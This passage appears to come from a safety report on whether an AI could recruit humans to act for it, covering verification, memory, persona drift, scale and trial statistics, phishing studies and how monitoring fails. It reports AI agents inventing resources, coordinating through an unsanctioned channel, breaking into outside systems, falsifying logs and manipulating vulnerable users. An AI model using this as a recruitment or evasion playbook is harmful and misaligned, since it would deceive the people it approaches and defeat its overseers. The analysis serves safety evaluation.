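If the allegations are accurate, Jonathan Gavalas prepared to commit violence for a system he knew was an AI. Google's statement that Gemini identified itself is consistent with this, and would mean that the disclosure didn't stop him. But the complaint also describes severe delusions, including a belief that the government was after him, and Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes a passage in which his father calls him a "vulnerable user". Like the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, this one is weak evidence about ordinary employees,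 but it suggests that a developer can't put the chance of someone knowingly acting for an AI at zero.

### When the target demands proof

A suspicious target might ask for a video call, which used to be a fairly good test but no longer is. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, cites a meta-analysis in which people correctly told fake media from genuine about 55.5 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (some $25 million) after a video conference with people who appeared to be familiar colleagues. Fraudsters had assembled the conference from fake recordings.

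At least three-quarters of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said that short video calls with a false face are also routine in romance-baiting. Human criminals arranged these calls, so the calls don't show that a model could do the same unaided. Whether it could is a matter of resources, since it depends largely on the tools available to it. A developer can reasonably point out that a text-only assistant has no face to show, but should not assume that a target would refuse to continue without seeing one.

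A target who checks through a separate channel, for instance by calling a colleague on a number they already have, is much harder to fool. Ashraf recommends this and found no record that the employee in Hong Kong had tried it. The check relies on the real institution to confirm the request, rather than on anyone's ability to spot a fake, and a model acting against its developer's wishes has nobody to confirm its request. Ashraf predicts that fraudsters will start intercepting these calls as more organisations insist on them, but nobody has yet tested this on a set of cases.

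If a company rule requires the check, it is a safeguard and belongs in a control argument. A developer can count it towards an inability claim only to the extent that employees would do it without the rule.

### Who would check, and at what stage

Low-level agents don't seem to ask for much proof of a recruiter's identity. In the exchange with "Privet Bot", the recruiter asked to see identification and gave none in return. People who take such jobs want to know whether they will be paid, and an advance is better evidence of that than a name. When recruiting them, an AI's lack of identity adds little to the problems it already has with money.

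An insider who risks decades in prison has every reason to ask who is making the offer and what will happen if the authorities find out. The romance-baiting experiment suggests that an AI can befriend such a person under a false name, and so get through the developing stage. The obstacle comes at agreement, when the target wants protection or a way out and starts to test whether the recruiter can provide it. The same problem may return during handling, because an agent who is losing their nerve needs to hear from someone with the power to help. The argument from identity is strongest at these points, but it does not cover insiders who act out of conviction or affection and ask for nothing in return, or those who never realise they are doing anything wrong.

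An office assistant's identity, by contrast, is not in doubt. It appears in the company's own software under a name that everyone recognises, and the employer has in effect vouched for it. In the scenario from Dassanayake and colleagues, the researchers who give a model access to its own weights know exactly which model made the request, but they can't see the motive behind it. They would need to verify the request itself, which people may be less inclined to do for a familiar colleague than for a stranger.

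For the claim to hold, about 399 out of every 400 people who would otherwise have helped the model would have to confirm the request with someone first, and then refuse. That would bring the chance of at least one success down to the permitted 0.1 per cent. If only nine out of ten did so, the chance would be about 4 per cent, because *p* in the invented example would fall to a tenth of its value. Both figures are the same as in the earlier case of a recruiter who never meets the target. Testers could measure the real proportion of employees who check by having the assistant make harmless but irregular requests and counting how many employees ask anyone else before they comply.

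## Can an AI keep up a relationship for weeks or months?

Once a target has accepted the recruiter, the recruiter may have to keep the relationship going until the target is ready to act. That takes patience and memory. An officer who waits six months for an official to lose faith in the government has to remember what the official was unhappy about. People also seem to open up more when they are remembered. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites research finding that long-term memory made CareCall, an AI system for public health check-ins, feel more familiar to people and encouraged them to disclose more about their health.

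### How a model remembers

A language model does not normally learn from its conversations. Anything it knows about a person has to be in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, when it writes a reply. The simplest way to give it a memory is to put the whole history of the relationship into the window. The model loses part of that history if it is too long to fit, and all of it if the next conversation starts with an empty window.

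How much this matters depends on the size of the window. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) published the conversations of ten people who had used an AI companion for 36 to 120 days. When a reply depended on something much earlier, a window of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) reached back far enough 11 per cent of the time, and a window of 128,000 tokens did so 45 per cent of the time. A window of one million tokens held each of the ten histories in full.

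Summarising old conversations and keeping only the summary takes less computation. But summaries lose qualifications, which can lead the model to contradict what the person said. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts". An official who said she would leak a document only if her minister lied to parliament could be summarised as willing to leak one.

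Many systems store separate notes instead, such as "Dan likes pizza", and add, change or delete them as the conversation goes on. A note the model made up looks just like one it took from a conversation, so an invented memory can last as long as a real one. Some designs make such errors hard to trace. In its survey of memory systems, *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) points out that several overwrite old notes without keeping a history, and that one deletes the original messages.

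Notes help only if the right ones reach the model at the right time. Retrieval software usually searches the store for notes that resemble the current message and copies the best few into the window. This can lead the model to confuse one person with another. In some of Garg and colleagues' tests, a model wrote that it did not remember the person in the question and then answered from somebody else's habits. The memory systems did well on that task overall, so the mistake was not common. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a related fault, "cross-user contamination", which can arise when one agent serves several people from a shared store.

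Some of these failures would hurt a recruiter more than others. People forget things too, and in the week-long texting study a volunteer forgave the AI for forgetting their name. Mentioning one target's divorce to another would be much worse, because the second target would learn that other people confide in the recruiter and that the recruiter repeats what they say.

### The AI Village event of June 2025

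An early public experiment shows how an invented memory can affect a long project. AI Digest, an organisation that explains AI to the public, runs the AI Village, where AI agents with their own computers, email and a shared group chat pursue goals over several weeks. In May 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They ran for two hours a day and wrote their own notes to carry over between sessions.

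According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a budget and began looking for a venue based on it. Another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was already negotiating with a venue when it learned that the price was $7,500. Then o3 referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. Sonnet took this as an instruction and created an empty file with a suitable name. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed.

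The agents also came to believe that they had lost responses to their sign-up form. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* quotes an organiser's explanation: "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". Gemini 2.5 Pro made some good artwork for the event but never managed to share it, and forgot about it.

On 18 June, 23 people came to the event in Dolores Park, San Francisco. It depended partly on human help. The organisers had told the agents to stop looking for venues and pick a park, users had taught the agents how to paste a working link, and a volunteer, Larissa Schiavo, hosted the evening.

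This is weak evidence about recruitment, since the agents were openly inviting people to a free and harmless event. It is also an outdated guide to what models can do. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that o3 regularly made up resources such as a phone or a budget, whereas GPT-5.2, which joined late in the year, had not done so. Tekofsky adds that the Village ran only one copy of each model, so it is hard to tell a model's habits from the effects of the notes that copy had written.

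The agents still made mistakes in 2026, but of a more ordinary kind. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* recounts that in February they signed up 13 volunteers to clean two parks. All their documents had given the wrong address for one of the parks, but they corrected it before anybody went there. In June they held another event in San Francisco. More than 70 people had said they would come, and 15 did. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes Claude Opus 4.8 taking 69 seconds to answer its cue because it was reorganising its memory. A language model wrote both accounts, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors.

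### Memory tests in 2026

The best memory systems now do very well on the standard tests. LongMemEval has 500 questions about long chat histories, including some about facts that changed and some whose answers aren't in the history. LoCoMo tests memory of very long artificial conversations. Zhu and Wu's system scored 95.6 per cent on LongMemEval and 93.6 per cent on LoCoMo. Invented memories have also become less of a problem. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) reports 99.55 per cent on LoCoMo questions designed to make a system claim false knowledge. Accuracy doesn't have to collapse as a relationship goes on, either. In *PreCoMem* (2026), it fell only from 84.3 to 82.0 per cent over 1,050 turns of conversation, during which the simulated user changed three times.

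Extremely long histories are still difficult. *Beyond a Million Tokens* introduced BEAM, a test with conversations of up to ten million tokens. Mem0's memory system scored 64.1 per cent on the one-million-token version and 48.6 per cent on the ten-million-token version, according to the company's *AI memory benchmarks in 2026* (2026). A developer should be careful about relying on the second figure, because the longest relationship in RealCompanion, with 12,627 messages over 115 days, still fitted into one million tokens. A recruiter would need years of chat at that rate to reach ten million, although an office assistant that also stored everyone's email and documents could get there sooner.

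A better reason to doubt the high scores is that a test question indicates what to look for, whereas in an ordinary conversation the model has to detect that something from the past matters. Behnam and colleagues found that this was much harder. Only 3.4 per cent of the messages in their random sample depended on anything outside the current thread, and the earliest message needed was typically more than 2,000 messages back. They tested whether a model could pick out the messages that needed memory when given each message and the three before it. It correctly identified 6 out of 40 and wrongly flagged 40 others.

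Models also overused memories. Changing the label on ten earlier messages from "earlier turns from this chat" to "retrieved memories" made models bring up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when nothing called for it.

The same study tested whether AI systems could work out what a person is like from months of conversation, which is close to what an officer does when assessing a target. Three systems, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read each person's full history and described them. The systems recovered 86 to 89 per cent of what was in the researchers' own description, but for every 100 correct details they added 70 to 80 that were not in it. Some of these additions may have been reasonable guesses, since the researchers' description was partly written by a model. But a recruiter that acts on a wrong guess about someone's motives can spoil the relationship,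 as Burkett warned about officers who assume that an agent cares only about money.

The results partly support and partly weaken the claim that an AI could not recruit people. A model that misjudges people and brings up the past at the wrong moment may put some targets off. But if about 97% of messages need no long-term memory, a model with a poor memory can seem attentive most of the time. The sample is small, and the messages that needed long-term memory were concentrated in the longest relationships. Three of the ten people sent no such messages in the sample.

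### Staying in character

A recruiter with a false identity also has to remember that identity. Language models can gradually depart from the character they have been told to play, which researchers call *persona drift*. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed explanation is that the original instructions influence the model less and less as other text fills the context window.

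*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models got worse at maintaining a character's knowledge, style and consistency as conversations grew longer. The decline was faster when the model was also pursuing a goal, as a recruiter would be. Behnam and colleagues cite ANCHOR, a 2026 test of AI companions that covered 27 characters and 2,008 conversations. The companions scored 44.4 per cent on its main measure of whether they stayed the same character over time, and their recall of the user's state was close to chance with each of the three kinds of memory tested.

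These results support the claim that an AI would struggle to pose as the same human for months. They are much weaker evidence about an AI office assistant, which has no invented life story to keep consistent.

Tests of recruitment may underestimate how long a model would keep trying. Testers often give a model its harmful aim through an instruction at the start. If the model loses track of that instruction after a few hundred messages, it will stop trying and look harmless. A model that acquired the aim in training would not depend on the instruction, so it might persist for longer. A long test should therefore check whether the model was still trying at the end.

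### When the recruiter leaves

Human recruiters also have a continuity problem. Intelligence officers move between posts, and although a new officer can read the agent's file, the agent has to start again with a stranger. Marc Polymeropoulos, who served in the CIA for 26 years, writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* that agents quite often have second thoughts when the officer who recruited them leaves. One told him that he knew whom he worked for, "but really I am spying for you, not the US government". Polymeropoulos finds it ironic that the bond that made the recruitment succeed also makes the handover so hard.

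An AI doesn't get tired, promoted or posted abroad, but its developer does withdraw it, often within a year or two. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. Claude Opus 4, one of the four agents behind the Dolores Park event, became unavailable through Anthropic's own service on 15 June 2026 (Make, *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*), three days before the event's first anniversary.

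Access to a model can also end without notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and had to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers. Fable 5 had been helping to prepare the AI Village's second event, planned for the next evening. The other agents went ahead with the event, using the materials Fable 5 had built.

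When one model replaces another, the new one can take over the same name, the same account and the complete record of every conversation, which is more than a new officer inherits from a file. The target may not be told that anything has changed. Romance-baiting gangs already do something similar when a senior specialist takes over a victim from a low-level worker and plays the same character. But people can notice the change, as users did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

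Those who do notice may get used to the replacement fairly quickly. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already used AI companions. By the third week, their perceptions of it had moved significantly closer to how they saw their own companions. These people were presumably more open to AI companionship than most, and taking risks for a chatbot requires much more than warming to it. Still, three weeks is a short interruption for a recruiter that can wait for months.

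The successor's aims may be a bigger obstacle. A new case officer works for the same service as the old one and wants the same secrets, but a new model might not share the old one's goal of recruiting people, and might even tell somebody what it finds in the notes. A developer can use this to support the claim that an AI could not recruit people, but only with evidence that the new model does not share that goal. Two models from the same company may have the same training flaw, and the old model's notes could influence the new one's behaviour.

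### What patience is worth

An officer who spends a week on one target cannot spend that week on another. An AI doesn't run between messages, so waiting a week requires little more than storing its notes. It does need something to start it again, such as a scheduled task or a message from the target. If the AI is an office assistant, employees restart it themselves whenever they ask it for help.

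But waiting has risks that have nothing to do with cost. In any week the model may contradict itself, a colleague may discover the relationship, the developer may withdraw the model, or the target may change jobs. Let *h* be the chance that something ends the relationship in a given week, and *aₜ* the chance that the target agrees if the recruiter asks after *t* weeks. If waiting costs nothing, another week is worthwhile as long as

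aₜ₊₁ × (1 − h) > aₜ

In other words, the target's willingness has to grow by enough to make up for the risk of losing them.

In the invented example, 10 per cent of targets agreed once a relationship had formed. Suppose that this figure applies after eight weeks and that only 2 per cent would agree if the recruiter asked at once. The other stages stay as they were, and the model tries all 400 employees independently:

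| Strategy | Weekly risk (*h*) | Relationships that last until the request | *p* | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at once | – | 100% | 0.02% | about 8% |
| Wait eight weeks | 2% | 85% | 0.085% | about 29% |
| Wait eight weeks | 5% | 66% | 0.066% | about 23% |
| Wait eight weeks | 20% | 17% | 0.017% | about 6% |

Waiting eight weeks is better than asking at once unless the weekly risk is above about 18 per cent. The first row matters most to a developer because a model that could not sustain a relationship for eight weeks could still ask straight away. Its chance of success would be 8 per cent, far above the 0.1 per cent limit in the rewritten claim.

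It is unknown how much of the weekly risk comes from bad memory, but the RealCompanion figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose a target sends 100 messages a week, of which 3.4 depend on the distant past. If the model mishandles a quarter of those, and one mistake in 20 makes the target break off contact, bad memory ends about 4 per cent of relationships each week. Only the 3.4 comes from data, and the other inputs are assumptions. If a better memory system cut the share of these messages that the model mishandles from a quarter to a twentieth, the weekly figure would fall below 1 per cent.

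| Length of relationship | Survive the current memory | Survive the better memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 71% | 93% |
| 52 weeks | 10% | 64% |

The improvement makes a modest difference over two months and a very large one over a year. A year matters because some targets become willing to be recruited only after a setback, such as being passed over for promotion, and a recruiter who is still in touch can be there when it happens.

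### Setting an expiry date

Weak memory therefore supports claims of inability only where the harmful act requires a long relationship, as with an insider who would need a year of reassurance before passing on secrets. It hardly matters for a low-level agent who accepts a job from a stranger in one afternoon, or for an employee who grants an assistant a small exception to the rules the first time it asks.

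Even for long relationships, the support for claims that an AI could not recruit people may not last. Memory depends heavily on the software around the model, so a customer can improve it without changing the model. Zhu and Wu ran their memory system with eight models and found that accuracy varied by only 3.4 percentage points. Garg and colleagues similarly found that giving a memory system a stronger model rarely helped, because the system's design limited it. A developer that tested a model with one kind of memory has therefore learned little about how it would do with another. Luna, the AI shop manager, lost track of its attendance policy until its operators told it to search its memory, which suggests that a small change is sometimes enough.

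A claim that relies on the AI's weak memory should therefore have an expiry date. It should also lapse early if anyone changes the model, enlarges its context window or connects it to a new store of notes. The rewritten claim already covers a fixed period, from 1 January to 31 March, but a developer might renew it every quarter without repeating the tests.

Testers could judge how long to rely on a claim that a model can't recruit people by giving the model an accurate record of everything the target has said so far. Behnam and colleagues did something similar for ordinary conversation, giving a model the exact earlier messages that a reply depended on. The average score for replies that really needed those messages rose by 0.455 on a scale from 0 to 2. If the model still failed the recruitment test with an accurate record, the developer would have found a weakness that better memory won't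 remove. If it succeeded, a software update that improved its memory could make the claim false.

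## What changes when one system approaches thousands of people

A poor memory, or the lack of a body or money, makes an AI less likely to win over any particular person, but it doesn't stop the AI from trying others. An AI that succeeds as rarely as a human officer can make many more attempts, so it may recruit people even if the officer never does. A developer who has estimated the chance of success with one person therefore still needs to know how many people the AI can reach.

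### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that an AI approaches *N* people, that each approach succeeds with probability *p*, and that no approach affects any other. One approach fails with probability 1 − p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

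The earlier figures for 400 employees came from this formula. When N × *p* is small, the answer is close to N × *p*, so doubling the number of targets roughly doubles the risk. The table gives results for the invented example, where *p* is 0.1 per cent, and for a recruiter with a handicap that makes success ten times less likely.

| People approached | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 0.3% |
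| 400 | 33% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | 63% |

A recruiter who is a tenth as likely to succeed with each target can expect as many recruits from 10,000 targets as another recruiter can from 1,000. This is true whether the lower success rate comes from never meeting the targets or from admitting to being an AI.

Approaching more people raises the chance of recruiting someone, unless recruitment includes a stage that nobody can pass, in which case the chance stays at zero. Establishing that the chance is zero requires a fact about the setting, for example that the model has no channel to anyone who could carry out the task. A run of failed tests can't establish it, because the chance could be small but above zero.

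The formula also assumes that every approach is a fresh start. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where a failed attempt leaves some progress intact. An AI might face a four-step task, with 100 attempts at single steps in total and a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt. Its chance of finishing is about one in a million if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but about 1.8 per cent if it keeps each step it has passed.

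Recruitment falls in between. The AI has to build a new relationship with each target, but it can keep what it has learned about the company. A target who turns down one request may also stay friendly enough to hear another.

### How many trials a developer would need

Dassanayake and colleagues attach a level of confidence to their 0.1 per cent maximum: a developer should be 99 per cent confident that the model succeeds less often than that on each task. If the true rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, *n* independent trials would all fail with probability 0.999^n. The developer needs enough trials to bring this below 1 per cent:

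n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,600

So the model would have to fail with about 4,600 people in a row. If all 22 volunteers in the week-long texting experiment had refused to install the app, the same calculation would have ruled out only success rates above about 19 per cent.

Even 4,600 failures would not support the rewritten claim, which covers all 400 employees together. Claims about whole campaigns need far more trials:

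| What the developer wants to show, with 99% confidence | *p* must be below | Trials without a success |
|---|---|---|
| The model succeeds with fewer than 0.1% of people | 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 |
| The chance of any success among 400 employees is below 0.1% | 1 in 400,000 | 1.8 million |
| The chance of any success among 10,000 people is below 1% | about 1 in a million | 4.6 million |

Nobody will run 4.6 million trials with human participants, and with fewer trials, finding no harm is very weak evidence at these rates. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the hypothesis that a harm occurs at a given rate with the hypothesis that it occurs at half that rate. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 trials and none of them produces the harm. That result at least doubles the odds in favour of the lower rate only if the higher rate is above about 14 in a million.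 If the higher rate is one in a million, the result raises those odds by about 5 per cent.

Kaur advises looking for other evidence in such cases, or for tests that separate safe models from dangerous ones more sharply, instead of asking for larger benchmarks. If a dangerous model passes a test nine times in ten and a safe one passes once in ten, a single run gives about as much evidence as 4,400 clean trials of an ordinary test for a one-in-1,000 harm. For recruitment, such a test might ask the model to get a small, irregular favour from people who already rely on it. A model that failed even at that would be unlikely to succeed at anything harder. Developers may not like the results, though, since many volunteers in the texting experiment installed the AI's app.

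Forecasting is another way to avoid millions of trials. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt in a set was to draw out a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. They then extrapolated from the riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompts in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

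This is impressive, but it depends on giving a model the same prompt many times. Testers can't reset a person and repeat the conversation. They could do this with simulated people, but the resulting forecast might not hold for real people.

Testing each stage of recruitment separately requires fewer trials but stronger assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a four-step task in which the AI fails all ten tests of each step. If every failure erases all progress, we can be 97.5 per cent confident that the AI's overall chance of success stays below 1 per cent for up to 185 attempts at single steps. If the AI keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only ten attempts.

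A reviewer should also ask what a developer has counted as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results published by AI companies. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks at which the model had 30 attempts each. The paper warns against treating either number as a count of independent trials. It adds that a "0%" with no denominator may be a small number rounded down. Similarly, 100 conversations with each of 46 volunteers are not 4,600 independent trials if the same cautious people refuse every time.

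### When a few people carry most of the risk

Some people are much easier to win over than others. Research on phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, illustrates this. A literature review in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports that in field studies, the risk of clicking was concentrated in a subset of users and also varied with a person's role and situation.

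The older *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) supports this only in part. Over 15 months, its researchers sent simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees of one organisation. A small number fell for several, but 32 per cent clicked at least once, so the company could not have removed the risk by finding a few gullible people and retraining them. Betraying an employer takes much more than the moment's inattention behind a click, so susceptibility to recruitment may well be rarer and more concentrated.

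Suppose one person in 1,000 would certainly help the AI and nobody else ever would. The average *p* is still 0.1 per cent. A study of 500 randomly chosen people has a 61 per cent chance of including nobody who would help, in which case the testers see only refusals. An AI that approaches 10,000 people will find about ten who would.

For a search among random strangers, this concentration makes no difference to the many-attempts formula, since each new stranger still has a one-in-1,000 chance of being the right person. It does matter inside a particular company. If the employees' individual probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, the formula becomes

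P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

For a given average chance of helping the AI, the chance that at least one person helps is lowest when everyone is equally susceptible. In a company of 1,000 people with an average of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one helps is 63 per cent if they are all equally susceptible and 100 per cent if one of them is certain to help. A developer who reports only the average can therefore understate the danger.

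Test samples may also leave out the people most susceptible to manipulation, because researchers have good ethical reasons to exclude volunteers who are mentally ill or in crisis. Jaswant Singh Chail, for example, would presumably have failed the screening for a study of manipulation. Outside a study, no such rule keeps an AI from approaching these people.

The risk grows if the AI can tell who is susceptible. In a 2025 experiment cited by Dassanayake and colleagues, Williams and colleagues trained language models to win good ratings from users. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users with harmful encouragement while behaving properly with the rest. If an AI could identify the one susceptible person in 1,000, it would need to approach one person instead of hundreds, and most of the staff would never see anything odd.

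### When the copies fail together

The many-attempts formula treats approaches as independent, but copies of the same model share the same weights and therefore the same faults. If one copy writes in a way that puts people off, the others probably do too.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the model has a fault that makes everyone refuse, and a 10 per cent chance that it has no such fault and succeeds with 1 per cent of people. The average *p* is again 0.1 per cent. With 10,000 targets, the chance of at least one success falls from above 99.9 per cent to 10 per cent. But if the model succeeds, it wins over about 100 people.

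Shared faults thus make it easier for a developer to show that nobody will be recruited, but not by enough here, because 10 per cent is still 100 times what the rewritten claim allows. They are also relatively easy to test for, since the tested copy has the same fault as the copies in use. About 460 trials without a success would rule out, with 99 per cent confidence, a model that succeeds with 1 per cent of people.

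A developer should not expect a fault in an AI's approach to recruiting to last, because copies of the AI can learn from each other's failures. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, although their set-up should have kept them apart. Copies that pooled their results could drop a bad opening line after the first hundred refusals.

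Events outside the model can also make attempts succeed or fail together, and these are harder to test for. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an abstract two-stage example in which a single hidden factor decides the outcome of every attempt in a campaign. In a company, the factor might be whether management has just announced redundancies. If the factor is favourable 1 per cent of the time, testers who examine each stage separately will measure a 1 per cent success rate for both. Multiplying the two rates gives a one-in-10,000 chance of success, but the real chance is one in 100, because the factor that gets the AI through the first stage also gets it through the second.

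### What a mass approach costs

Writing personal messages to thousands of people used to take a lot of skilled labour. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, measured how far AI has changed this. They sent simulated phishing emails to more than 7,700 employees of a German university. For 3,310 of them, small language models running on the researchers' own hardware searched the web for information about each recipient, wrote a short profile, chose an invented sender and composed an email. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 people by hand, using the same kind of information. The rest received generic messages.

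| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Personal, written by the researcher | 24.2% |
| Personal, written by AI | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |

The human was clearly better, but took nearly 12 hours on 100 emails. The AI took about 45 seconds on each, using a single graphics processor, at a cost of about three cents. At those speeds, the human gets two clicks an hour and the AI gets eight. This is a smaller version of the tenfold handicap discussed earlier, since the AI is less than half as effective with each person but still gets more clicks in the same time.

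The AI's 10 per cent may be an underestimate. The university had warned its staff to expect phishing tests, and the researchers deliberately used small open models rather than the best available. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found no difference between AI and human experts: each got 54 per cent of people to click. That experiment had only 101 participants in four groups, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

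Czybik and colleagues also found that people with the most information about them online were significantly less likely to click on the AI's emails. The models tended to stray from the facts when they had many to work with. This slightly supports the developer's case, because it suggests collecting more data on a target doesn't automatically make an AI more persuasive.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives an even lower estimate of 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, and under one cent even with the most expensive model tested. On these two studies' figures, a first message to 10,000 people would cost between $20 and $300. Most of the cost of recruiting someone comes from the conversation that follows, which neither study measured.

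### Twenty million advertisements

Human recruiters already approach people in bulk when each approach takes little effort, as Russia's recruitment of saboteurs shows. The independent news outlet Vot Tak monitored job-search chats on Telegram and found more than 20 million advertisements in 2026 that concealed offers of arson and other sabotage. LRT English's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026) gives a shortened version of the investigation, and The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries* reproduces a map that dates the posts to between 1 January and 1 June. On 12 May alone, about 10,000 nearly identical posts named the same contact, an account called "Jan Pol".

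The figure counts posts, and the same job-seeker may have scrolled past hundreds of them. Nobody knows how many people replied. The figure also needs some caution. 24 Канал's *Россия вербует агентов в Европе через Discord* (2026) reports that in November, Ukraine's military intelligence service said Russia had placed more than 20 million such advertisements since the start of the year, but on Discord, a different platform. The service also described the same throwaway accounts with Indian and Iranian phone numbers. Two separate campaigns could have reached the same total, but it seems more likely that somebody reused Vot Tak's number and got the platform wrong.

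The results are small by comparison. Ukrainian courts issued 47 convictions for sabotage or terrorism in the first five months of the year, and in 33 of those cases recruitment took place through Telegram. Ukraine's security service counted around 800 crimes on Russia's behalf in 2025. If the crimes continued at the same rate in 2026, there was roughly one for every 60,000 advertisements. This ratio divides crimes by posts, and some of the criminals never saw an advertisement, so it is not an estimate of *p*. But it fits Kannik's description of the method as "trash fishing".

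Nothing in the investigation suggests that an AI wrote the advertisements, and copying one text 10,000 times doesn't require one. An AI would make more difference once people reply. The man behind "Jan Pol", who called himself Sasha, complained to an undercover reporter that he received 100 to 150 messages a day and spent 18 hours a day answering people. He claimed to earn $15,000 a month for this. If both claims are true, his employers pay about $4 for every message he receives and couldn't handle many more messages without hiring more people, whereas an AI could answer all of them at once.

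### What limits the number of targets

An AI can write to 10,000 people only if it has a way to reach them. Messaging services delete accounts that send spam, and many of those that posted Vot Tak's advertisements lasted only a few days. The recruiters bought replacements. One contact appeared in about 1.9 million posts offering to buy Telegram accounts, and he told a reporter that he wanted accounts at least ten years old.

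Telegram has removed 43.5 million channels, but criminals have come back under new names, according to an Open Measures analysis cited in *43,5 миллиона удаленных каналов* (Antipov, 2026). A model that has no money and can't open accounts would find these obstacles much harder to overcome than Russia does, so a developer can count them as safeguards for as long as the setting guarantees that the model has no money and can't open accounts.

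An AI cannot reach some targets however many messages it sends. SCSP points out that people with the most sensitive knowledge may avoid electronic communication for security reasons, and that they often hold important discussions face to face. A mass campaign is likely to find careless and discontented people, but these may not include anyone the AI needs.

A developer's best reason to think that scale won't help the AI is probably that few people have the right access. If only ten of the 400 employees in the rewritten claim can copy the model to an outside server, the chance of at least one success at a *p* of 0.1 per cent falls from 33 to 1 per cent. That is still ten times the limit, but the developer now needs to show only that *p* is below 1 in 10,000. This takes about 46,000 trials without a success instead of 1.8 million, which is expensive but no longer unrealistic.

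The other 390 employees can be left out of the calculation only if they can't help indirectly. One of them might persuade a colleague who has access, or approve a change to the permissions. Sasha's network encourages recruits to persuade others by paying them $100 for every new saboteur they bring in. The developer can at least check whether an ordinary employee's chance of copying the model directly is zero. Testers don't have to persuade anybody to do this, because they can log in with an ordinary employee's permissions and try to copy it.

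## How likely an AI recruiter is to be caught, and by whom

If an AI writes to thousands of people, any of them could report it, and one report could end the whole campaign. A developer may therefore argue that somebody would stop the model before it found a person willing to help. The alarm rate, written *d*, is the probability that one approach raises an alarm that ends the campaign. It belongs in a control argument, which most developers would need because nearly every calculation so far has put the chance of success above the 0.1 per cent that the rewritten claim allows.

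### From a record to an alarm

The main reason to expect a high alarm rate for an AI is that a company can keep every word its assistant writes. But a log leads to an alarm only if somebody keeps it, reads it before the harmful act, recognises the manipulation and has the power to stop the model. These probabilities multiply, as the stages of recruitment do. Suppose a company keeps every log but reads only 10 per cent of conversations in time. Its reviewers recognise 20 per cent of the recruitment attempts they read, and half of their reports reach someone who can switch the model off. Then

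d = 1 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 1%

The company has a complete record of every attempt and still raises the alarm on only one in 100.

The hardest part of catching an AI recruiter can be reading the transcripts in time. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security exercises, including the one in which a model tried to pay for a phone number, and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, in one case as early as April. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed. The review also missed a break-in from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR, when the record of it was about seven months old. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had a model read the 9.2 million that a first pass picked out. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

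A log may also be wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face and found that in about 7 per cent of them the agents had falsified small parts.

### Who might notice

Four parties could report an AI recruiter: the provider that runs the model, the target's employer, the platform that carries the messages, and the target. Each sees a different part of what happens.

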